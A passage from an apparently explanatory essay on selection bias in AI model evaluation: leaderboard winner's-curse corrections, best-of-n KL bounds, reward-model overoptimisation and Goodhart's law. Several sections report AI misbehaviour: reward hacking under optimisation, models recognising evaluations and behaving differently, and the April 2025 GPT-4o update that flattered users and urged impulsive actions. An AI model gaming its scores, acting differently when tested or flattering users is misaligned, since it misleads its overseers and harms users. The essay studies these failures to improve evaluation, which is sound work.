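Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) is named for the same effect in business decisions, such as choosing the project with the highest estimated value. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, explains that the mistake is to take the chosen option's estimate at face value, and that the decisions themselves aren't bad.

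In the invented pipeline, with s at 1 point and separate questions for each candidate, the top scorer of the eight is on average 0.6 points better than a candidate picked at random. With a perfect evaluation, it would be 1.4 points better. Of any two candidates, the one with the higher score is truly better about 64% of the time, or 80% with 4,000 questions. So the developer should normally keep the top scorer but shouldn't report that it is 3.2 points better than the average candidate.

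The overstatement is often substantial even when the choice is usually right. Smith and Winkler calculated it for three options, with noise of one standard deviation in each estimate, and their 2007 correction gives these figures:

| Gap between true values | Average overstatement | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

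Both the gaps and the overstatement are in units of the noise. The original paper's figures for the overstatement were too low, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1.

Choosing the top scorer can be a mistake when some scores are much noisier than others. Suppose the pool average is 70% and s is 1 point. Candidate A scores 74% on 100 questions, and candidate B scores 72% on 2,000. About 5% of A's lead over the average is likely to be real, compared with about 49% of B's. Their expected true scores are therefore 70.2% and 71.0%, which makes B the better choice. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". When every candidate has answered the same number of questions, the adjustment shrinks all the leads by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged.

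### Measuring the effect on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards compare far more models than most developers train at one stage, and some publish each model's result on each task. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) uses these per-task results to estimate how much the top score on each of 14 benchmarks overstates the winning model's true performance. The benchmarks cover software engineering, customer service, instruction following and response quality as rated by a judge model.

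The method starts from a table with a row for each task and a column for each model. It draws m rows at random, with replacement, and ranks the models on that sample. It then subtracts the top model's score on the full table from its score on the sample. The difference shows how much the draw favoured that model. The method repeats this 5,000 times and averages the differences. Small samples are noisier than the full table of N tasks, so it multiplies the average by √(m / N). The result is the amount to subtract from the leader's published score. Drawing whole rows means that a hard task is hard for every model in the sample, as it was in the original test.

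In a standard bootstrap, each sample has as many rows as the table. The leader's published lead is then about as large as the noise in the samples, so the leader wins more of them than it should, and the method treats some of its original luck as quality. Smaller samples are noisier, so closely matched models win them about equally often. For a benchmark with 500 tasks, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues drew 268 rows at a time. In simulations, this removed about 85% of the average overstatement, compared with 68% for the standard bootstrap.

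The main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from 12 code repositories. In a snapshot from February 2026, it had 173 entries, each a model together with the software that runs it. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. The method subtracts 0.9 points, which gives 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this correction.

The same samples show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. The researchers gave each entry a rank interval that covers at least the middle 80% of the ranks it received across the samples. For both leaders, the interval runs from 1 to 6.

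They then grouped the entries into tiers, working down from the top of the leaderboard and adding entries to a tier as long as all its members' intervals shared at least one rank. The top tier of SWE-bench Verified has 13 of the 173 entries, and all 13 intervals include sixth place. With 99% intervals, the top tier grows to 29 entries.

The correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across the 14 benchmarks and was more than 1 point on seven of them. On 12 of the 14, at least two models shared the top tier. Some examples:

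| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Correction for first place (points) | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench, requests from real users | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |

The largest corrections are on the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. The telecom benchmark is also short, but its leader was far enough ahead that luck had little effect on who came first.

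### How well the correction works

To check the method, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random 200 times. They ranked the models on one half, calculated the correction from that half alone, and scored the same models on the other half. The size of the average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. Both errors are larger than they would be for the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks.

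The correction cut the average error from 1.96 to 0.18 points on SWE-bench Verified, and from 7.83 to 3.22 points on LiveBench instruction following, where each half had only 25 tasks. On the Tau2 airline benchmark, the correction was too large and left the winner's score 1.59 points too low.

The researchers also simulated 100 leaderboards similar to SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every model's true score. On average, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points too high after it. The typical error in a single winner's score, whether too high or too low, fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction removes most of the upward bias from choosing the top scorer but leaves most of the ordinary noise.

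The method's proof assumes that tasks are independent draws from one distribution, and that models fall into groups whose members have exactly equal true scores, with clear gaps between groups. The researchers regard the exact ties as a simplification. Without them, the method's behavior depends on how close the leading models are. In one simulation, two models had true scores of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The worse model won 43% of the time, and the correction reduced the overstatement from 1.23 points to 0.22. When the gap was 10 points, the true overstatement was less than 0.01 points, but the method still subtracted 0.18.

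Tasks from the same repository may not be independent. When the researchers treated each repository's tasks as a block, the correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified hardly changed, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. On the telecom benchmark, treating related tasks as blocks raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points. That benchmark has only three blocks, so the check is rough, but it shows that the tiers depend on whether tasks are assumed to be independent.

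The method also treats the models' published answers as fixed, so it doesn't count the variation from running the models again. And it assumes a fixed set of models. If a developer uses the scores to decide what to try next, the set depends on luck too. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using separate questions for reporting.

### From a leaderboard to a private pool

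Keeping an evaluation private prevents its questions from leaking into training data, but it doesn't prevent the winner's curse, which comes from sampling noise. The developer in the invented pipeline can use the same method with a table of 500 rows and eight columns, without any new training runs or model answers.

The sizes of these corrections don't carry over to the eight SFT candidates. The SWE-bench Verified figure of 0.9 points is for 173 entries, many of them built on very different models. On the 14 benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst scores was typically about 15 standard errors. Among the SFT candidates it is 2.4, which is smaller than the gap usually seen among ten equally good models with independent noise. Because the candidates answered the same questions, that comparison makes them look closer than they are, but it still suggests that the developer should allow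 for near-ties. When Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues simulated small pools of tied models, samples much smaller than their default gave more accurate results. With 500 questions, samples of about 22 rows, the square root of 500, came close to the best results.

Using more questions reduces the problem in both settings. Based on the SWE-bench Verified correction, the researchers estimate that it would take about 630 tasks to keep the leader's average overstatement to 1 point and about 2,500 to keep it to half a point. Keeping it to a tenth of a point would take about 63,000.

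Developers also test models privately and enter the best one on public leaderboards, which adds a second layer of selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and allowed some companies to test many versions and publish only the best score. If 27 variants were equally good and their noise were independent, the best score would be about two standard errors too high on average. A correction based on the public leaderboard can't remove this bias, because the other 26 scores aren't on it.

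## Comparison with best-of-n and rejection sampling

Choosing among eight models by score is similar to choosing among eight responses by score. Researchers know much more about choosing responses, because they can sample thousands of them with little compute and see what happens as the choice gets more selective. Their results show how strongly choosing among models optimizes for a score, and how much more strongly training on that score does.

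### The response-level procedures

Best-of-n runs while people use the model. For each prompt, the system draws n responses independently, scores them, usually with a reward model, and returns the best. The developer pays to generate all n responses.

Rejection sampling, in its statistical sense, draws one response at a time and returns the first whose score clears a threshold. If a fraction a of the model's responses clear the threshold, this takes 1/a draws on average.

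Developers can use best-of-n for training by running it on training prompts and fine-tuning the model on the winning responses. The new model then gives responses like those best-of-n would pick, but draws only one per prompt. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, fine-tune a model to imitate best-of-n in this way. They show that best-of-n produces essentially the same responses as RLHF would with a transformed reward that keeps the responses in the same order.

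| Procedure | What the developer draws | Number of draws | When the choice happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Responses | Often 4 to 100 per prompt | At every prompt in use | Highest score |
| Rejection sampling | Responses | 1/a per prompt on average | At every prompt in use | Any score above a threshold |
| Fine-tuning on the best responses | Responses | 10 to 30 or more per prompt | At every training prompt | Highest score |
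| Choosing a model | Whole models | A handful | Once per stage | Highest score, often after a gate |

A gate applies a threshold to whole models, so a developer who trains candidates one at a time until one passes is doing rejection sampling with models. The strictness of the threshold determines how selective this is, regardless of how many candidates the developer trains. Under a "highest score" rule, each extra candidate makes the choice more selective.

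In best-of-n and rejection sampling, a reward model usually scores each response once, while a candidate model's score is an average over hundreds of questions. Averaging reduces sampling noise but not proxy error.

### Measuring how far selection moves a model

The usual measure of how much selection changes a model's behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of ln(p/q) over the responses that the new process produces, where p is a response's probability under the new process and q is its probability under the original model. It is zero if selection changes nothing. The unit is the nat, or the bit (about 0.69 nats) if the logarithm is to base 2.

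For best-of-n, give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the model's own responses that score lower. A single random response is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n responses ranks below u only if all n do, which has a probability of uⁿ. The slope of this curve, n × uⁿ⁻¹, is the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of a response at rank u. For the winning response, the average of ln u is −1/n, so

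KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 8, this is 2.08 − 0.88 = 1.20 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same response. When some draws are identical, choosing between them changes nothing, so the true distance is smaller.

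Their example is a model with only two answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-8 returns the good answer unless all eight draws are bad, so it succeeds 255 times out of 256. The true distance is 0.67 nats. Even if the model always gave the good answer, the distance would be only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely response. If n is 8 and no response has a probability above one in a million, the error is at most about 0.0001 nats. The formula is therefore nearly exact for long answers, which a model rarely repeats word for word, but can be far too high for one-word answers.

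OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the distance for a threshold rule as −ln a, where a is the fraction of responses accepted. Accepting only the top eighth of responses moves the model by 2.08 nats, compared with 1.20 for best-of-8. The threshold rule is stricter because best-of-8 returns a mediocre response whenever all eight draws are mediocre.

The distance also limits how much the score can rise. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a selection method that moves the model by K nats can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K). According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh and Nitsure), this kind of bound holds as long as extreme scores are about as rare as in a bell curve. With bell-curve scores, best-of-8 gains 1.42σ, most of the 1.55σ possible at its distance.

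### One choice among eight models

The ranking evaluation affects the chosen model only through the developer's choice among the eight candidates. That choice supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, however many questions the evaluation has, so the three stages of the hypothetical pipeline supply at most 9 bits. This assumes that the developer uses the scores for nothing else. A developer who reads the wrong answers and rewrites the training data for the next stage passes on much more information.

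The best-of-n formula also applies to models if all eight come from independent runs of the same recipe. Choosing the highest-scoring one then moves the distribution of models by at most 1.20 nats from that of a single run.

Selection also can't make any outcome more than n times as likely as it was, because one of the n draws has to produce it. Suppose one in 100 runs of a recipe produces a model with a hidden defect that raises its score so much that it always wins. With eight candidates, the chance of choosing a defective model is the chance that at least one has the defect, which is 7.7%. Similarly, best-of-8 can raise the probability of a bad answer from one in a million to at most eight in a million.

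### What happens when selection goes too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens at much greater distances. They needed too many measurements to pay for human judgments, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the goal. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for testing.

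The researchers took a language model from the GPT-3 series and optimised its responses for the proxy score, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, which they called overoptimisation.

They fitted a curve for each method, with d as the square root of the KL distance from the original model and the original model's gold score set to zero:

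best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the method and on the proxy. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Best-of-8 then has a d of at most 1.10 and a gold score of about 0.80. The gold score peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about n = 147. With n = 60,000, it falls to 0.66, which is lower than the score for best-of-8.

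Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted new results well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

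Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't explain the decline, because responses with higher proxy scores would still have higher gold scores on average, though the gain would be smaller than it appears. The same formula splits a winning model's lead into a real part and luck. Gao and colleagues think the proxy mostly fails on responses unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers in that data are usually better, the proxy may keep rewarding length when the answers are already too long.

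The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in RLHF training runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while scores on other evaluations peak and then fall.

### Later work on the same problem

Gao and colleagues studied a fixed proxy, but in practice developers often collect new comparisons and train a new reward model between rounds. Under the simplifying assumptions that α and β stay constant and d adds up across rounds, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k equal rounds would raise the final gold score by βd log k.

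*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this approach over four rounds with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With only one round, the gold score fell below zero once the distance passed about 200 nats. In later rounds, the gold score improved and the proxy tracked it more closely, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

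The researchers got the best results by training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the language model from its supervised version in every round. When they instead continued from the latest language model, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Better reward models did not repair the damage from earlier rounds. These experiments used a language model with only 410 million parameters, so the point at which the gold score collapses could be quite different for larger models.

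Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of comparison data. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy and K is the distance from the original model. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation should bring no more gain.

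The experiments tested how the peak gold gain depends on M, the number of comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain closely followed √log M. The pattern also held when noise flipped about a third of the labels. The gain grows very slowly, since √log M rises by only about 40% over this 500-fold increase in M.

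The proxy doesn't always fail as n grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, tested 13 reward models on five tasks with verifiable answers, drawing up to 32 responses per prompt. The eighth of responses that the reward model ranked highest had lower average quality than the whole pool in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, all of them on MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

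In those cases, correctness began to fall at very small n. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, it peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three other reward models, it was best not to select at all, and selecting from 32 responses lowered correctness by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. Gui, Shao and colleagues used half of each task's data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. Compared with best-of-32, the limit raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad cases, but by only 0.85 points across all 65. These pools held only 32 responses per prompt. The researchers also drew 256 answers per problem on two sets of maths problems, MATH-500 and GSM8K, and found no clear decline when the reward model was given both the question and the answer. They also show theoretically that rare but very large errors may not become visible until n is even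 higher.

Other researchers have made selection depend less sharply on the score. Soft best-of-n picks a response at random but favors higher-scoring ones, so one inflated score doesn't decide the outcome. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots, choosing among 75 possible actions. The improvement was modest, and no single amount of randomness was best for both safety and task success. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes drawing a random number of responses instead of a fixed n, which closely approximates the best trade-off between proxy score and distance.

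Another approach changes the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a reward model to give low scores to the responses that best-of-n would pick, while still agreeing with the human preference data. The aim is to remove inflated scores without penalising good responses. They tested it on a task of summarising online posts, with a judge model comparing each summary with one written by a person. The original model won 25.6% of these comparisons. The other win rates were:

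| Method | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty on distance | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without the penalty | 7.2% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic model made reinforcement learning safe without a penalty on distance, even though the resulting model was 114 nats from the reference. But its best result was only 0.6 points above that of the ordinary reward model with the penalty. Its advantage in best-of-n ranged from 2.6 points at n = 128 to 9.8 points at n = 16.

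### What carries over to choosing among models

When choosing among models, as among responses, a more accurate score helps more than extra candidates, because a poor proxy limits the gain from adding candidates. Selection also has little effect when the candidates are nearly the same, as with the two-answer model or a pool of fine-tuned models that barely differ.

The failures on programming problems show that a small n isn't always safe. If higher-scoring models tend to be worse across the whole range of scores, choosing from even two will do harm, and adding candidates will do more. If only the very highest scorers are worse, a small pool can still help while a larger one does harm, as with Eurus-RM-7B. An evaluation can agree with the goal overall and still have this problem, because the choice depends mainly on the top of the ranking, so a developer should check the highest-scoring candidates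 most carefully.

The method Gui, Shao and colleagues used to set a limit on n is harder to apply to choosing among fine-tuned models. They had many prompts, each with 32 responses of known quality. A developer has one pool of eight models and can't measure exactly how well any of them meets the goal, so they can't plot a reliable curve of true quality against n.

The positions of the peaks don't carry over either, because they depend on the particular reward model and on how the responses vary. The developer also can't use the 1.20 nats as evidence that the chosen model has stayed close to the previous one. That figure compares the winner with another run of the same recipe, and every candidate may already be far from the starting model because of its own training.

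Soft selection is also less useful for choosing models than for choosing responses. Better responses to other prompts can balance a bad random choice for one prompt, but a developer chooses only one model per stage and gets all of its behaviour.

### Why training on a score exploits it harder

Suppose a scoring program gives extra marks for long answers, although users don't want them. Within one model, the length of answers to a typical prompt has a standard deviation of 100 words. The average lengths of eight candidate models have a standard deviation of 10 words. If length alone decided the score, best-of-8 would lengthen the typical answer by about 142 words, but choosing the best of eight models would lengthen it by about 14. Reinforcement learning could keep making answers longer, because each update starts from a model that previous updates have already trained to write longer answers.

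The difference comes partly from how much information reaches the model, since reinforcement learning supplies feedback on every response. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post about fine-tuning, relays an estimate by the researcher John Schulman for a typical maths dataset. With about 10,000 problems, 32 responses to each and at most about one bit of feedback per response, training receives at most about 320,000 bits. Choosing one of eight models gives at most 3 bits. However, much of the feedback in reinforcement learning may teach the model to do the task properly. Schulman's estimate also helps to explain why Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that reinforcement learning works as well when it trains only a small set of added weights as when it trains the whole model.

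Training can also make rare behaviour common. Best-of-8 can raise a response's probability at most eightfold. If a developer fine-tunes on the selected responses and repeats the process with the new model, the maximum increase is 64-fold after two rounds and more than 30,000-fold after five. Llama 2's developers similarly repeated selection, drawing answers from the latest model. Reinforcement learning makes many small updates, each building on the last, so it can reach responses that the original model would almost never have produced. Gao and colleagues found that the KL distance grows roughly with log n in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty.

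In the summarisation experiment, with the same ordinary reward model, best-of-64 raised the win rate from 25.6% to 32.0%, while reinforcement learning without a penalty lowered it to 7.2% and moved the model 192.6 nats. Best-of-64 can't move a model more than 3.2 nats from the distribution it samples from. Reinforcement learning did better than best-of-64 when a penalty kept the distance to 9.2 nats.

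Training on a score is not always worse than choosing by it. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy score instead of the same KL distance, and that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. They therefore advise against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Training usually exploits a score more because it can raise the score much further, but a developer who stops early enough can avoid much of the damage. A developer choosing among eight models can't get a higher score than the best candidate already has.

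## When the evaluation measures something other than the goal

Adding questions to the evaluation reduces sampling noise but not proxy error. The effect of proxy error on the choice of model depends on how that error varies among the candidates.

### Quality plus an irrelevant part

Write each candidate's score, free of sampling noise, as

S = V + B,

where V is the candidate's quality on the goal and B is the part of the score that has nothing to do with the goal. B might come from a habit of ending answers in exactly the form the marking program checks for. Measure V and B in percentage points from the pool average. The developer sees only S.

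Suppose V and B are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. S then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41 points, and the highest-scoring of eight candidates leads the average by 1.42 × 1.41 = 2.0 points. Because V and B vary equally, each contributes half of that lead on average, so only 1.0 point is real. With a perfect evaluation, the developer would have gained 1.42 points over the average candidate, so this one captures about 70% of the possible gain.

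The calculation is the same as the one that splits a lead into quality and luck, but unlike luck, B persists on new questions of the same kind. For the SFT winner in the invented pipeline, about 1.7 points of the 2.4-point lead would probably survive on such questions. If V and B had equal and independent spreads, only about 0.85 of those 1.7 points would be quality. The standard error doesn't help separate V from B, because it measures only sampling uncertainty.

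V and B may also be related. Under a fixed training budget, examples that teach a habit the test rewards take the place of examples that teach something users need. The candidates with the highest B may then have the lowest V. If V has a standard deviation of 1, B has a standard deviation of b, and their correlation is ρ, the winner's average quality is

k(n) × (1 + ρb) / √(1 + b² + 2ρb),

where k(8) is 1.42, as before. If b is 2 and ρ is −0.6, the top of the fraction is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and the bottom is √2.6 = 1.61. The winner's average quality is −0.18, slightly worse than that of a candidate picked at random, although its score is 2.3 points above average.

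| Spread of B | Correlation with V | Winner's lead in score | Winner's lead in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 2.3 | −0.18 |

In this model, ranking does harm when ρb is below −1. That requires B to vary more than quality and to be negatively correlated with it. If quality varies more than B, the top scorer is better than average whatever the correlation.

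When ranking does harm, comparing more candidates makes it worse. With sixteen candidates, the winner's average quality falls from −0.18 to −0.22. Adding questions makes it worse too, because it reduces the sampling noise that weakens the link between B and rank. If each score also had independent sampling noise of 2 points, roughly what 500 questions give, the winner's average quality would be −0.11.

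The developer can't work out b or ρ from the scores, because many combinations of V and B produce the same spread in S. They need a second measure closer to the goal, but even then a correlation estimated from eight candidates has a standard error of nearly 0.4.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a proxy can make it diverge from the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together.

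In the regressional form, which is the independent case above, choosing the highest S selects for B as well as V, so the winner's quality falls short of its score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable, since no measure is exact. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. It describes the regressional form as probably the easiest to beat, with a Bayesian adjustment. As with sampling noise, the adjustment leaves the ranking unchanged, so the top scorer is still the best choice.

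In the extremal form, the score tracks the goal among ordinary models but not among unusual ones. Suppose a developer ranks candidates with a judge model. Past candidates averaged 150 to 300 words per answer, and those with longer answers really were better. The developer then tries a wider range of learning rates, and one candidate averages 900 words. The judge ranks it first, but users find its answers tiresome.

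Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes for this. The proxy may be too simple to capture the true relationship, such as a straight line fitted to the flat-looking part of a curve. Or the regime may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for, so its readings no longer predict damage in the same way. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change can be sudden. Eight runs of one recipe will seldom include a very unusual model, but a wide sweep of settings might.

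The causal form requires the developer to intervene. Candidates that pass more coding questions may also be better at debugging users' programs, because both depend on the same skill. If the developer then trains new candidates on thousands of problems in the test's format, their coding scores can rise without that skill improving. Training on the test questions themselves is an extreme case. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of intervention to a teacher changing pupils' grades, which raises the grades without the pupils learning anything.

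Under their definition, a developer who only ranks existing candidates can't cause this form of failure. Gao and colleagues use the term more broadly. In their example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model learns to favour length. Selecting with that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better. They expected this failure to look much like the regressional form in their experiments.

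The adversarial form involves another agent with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. In model selection, the other agent can be a team that gains if its candidate wins and therefore tunes it to the evaluation used for ranking.

The agent can also be the candidate itself, if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies but warned that later ones might not be. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. A model that recognises a test may not game it, but its good behaviour on the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour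 in use.

### Rare but very large errors

The calculations so far assume that B follows a bell curve, in which very large values are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that selection can go much worse when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows.

Suppose a candidate's quality V and evaluation error B add up to a score of 10, when the average is zero. If V and B both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, each is most likely about 5, because one value of 10 is far rarer than two values of 5. If B instead has a heavy tail, B is most likely about 10 and V is near average. A very high score is then evidence of a large error and gives almost no information about quality.

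Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this for selection above a threshold, assuming that V and the error are independent. If the error has a heavy enough tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average V of the candidates above the threshold approaches the average V of all candidates as the threshold rises, so very strict selection is no better than none. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected candidates rises without limit.

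*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. With bell-curve errors, it finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

Suppose an evaluation measures quality perfectly for 98% of candidate models, but the other 2% have a flaw that adds 10 points to their score and is unrelated to their quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, a flawed model will almost always win when the pool contains one.

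| Candidates | Chance that a flawed one wins | Winner's average quality | With a perfect evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 1.22 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 28% | 1.30 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 48% | 1.17 | 2.07 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.90 | 2.34 |

The developer does best with a pool of around sixteen candidates. With 64, the winner is worse on average than with eight, even though the evaluation scores 98% of the candidates correctly. Because the flaw always adds the same 10 points, the winner's average quality would eventually rise again once the pool was large enough to contain many flawed candidates. If the errors had a true heavy tail, it would not, because the winner would be whichever candidate had the most extreme error.

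Heavy-tailed errors also weaken the penalty on KL distance in RLHF. A model can raise its average reward by giving a few extreme responses. If one response in a thousand earns a reward of 10,000, the average rises by 10. When the reward is heavy-tailed, the original model gives extreme responses often enough that making them slightly more common adds almost no KL distance. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can reach any average reward this way while staying arbitrarily close to the original. If quality has a light tail, the model may be no better than the original.

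They then tested whether real reward models behave this way. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and found that the rewards roughly followed a bell curve. A smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens were similar, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards, but those they found scored only about 2 points above normal and were so improbable that using them would have greatly increased the distance. These results suggest that the errors were light-tailed, at least for two reward models from 2024 or earlier.

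Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome, though. The theorem that quality keeps rising requires error and quality to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward errors probably violate this. In the example with a correlation of −0.6, error and quality both follow bell curves, but the winner is still worse than average.

Capping the score limits the effect of extreme errors. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so if the pool averages 70%, no candidate can beat that average by more than 30 points. With an uncapped score, such as an average reward or the factor by which a model speeds up a program, a few extreme answers can decide the ranking.

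### Why splitting the data may not help

A common precaution against the winner's curse is to choose with one part of the data and measure the winner with another. This works when the errors are random, but *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that it can fail when the errors are systematic. The paper studies decisions such as which city to send a refugee to. An analyst fits a statistical model to past outcomes, uses it to find the best decisions, and often uses a similar model to estimate how well those decisions would work.

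Their simplest example is a treatment with a dose between 0 and 1. The true benefit rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the dose rises to 0.99, then falls back to 0 at a dose of 1. The analyst has unlimited data from randomly assigned doses and fits a straight line through zero. The line is very accurate for most doses, and its typical error over the whole range is about 6. It predicts that the best dose is 1, with a benefit of 99.5, but the true benefit at that dose is 0.

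Splitting the data doesn't reveal the mistake. With unlimited data, both halves give the same line, so the second line makes the same wrong prediction as the first. The optimisation has found the one small region where the line is badly wrong. Statisticians call such a line misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can match the truth.

Bastani and colleagues also built a simulated version of the refugee problem in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The standard method still estimated gains in employment of about 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% reported in published work on refugee matching. They surveyed 55 papers that estimated gains from optimised decisions, and all but two used this method.

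The result doesn't apply directly to eight candidates that answer test questions. When the list of options is fixed and the analyst measures each one's average without bias, a fresh sample removes the winner's curse. A program that marks 500 new answers gives an unbiased estimate of a candidate's pass rate, but not of V.

The problem is more likely when a learned judge produces the scores. A developer might train one reward model on half of the human comparisons, use it to choose a candidate, and check the choice with a second reward model trained on the other half. If raters prefer longer answers, both reward models are likely to learn that preference, and the second will then give the chosen candidate a high score because its answers are long, even if they are no better. A held-out evaluation helps against proxy error only if its errors differ from those of the evaluation used to rank the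 candidates.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure of this kind in an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and explains how the update passed review. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

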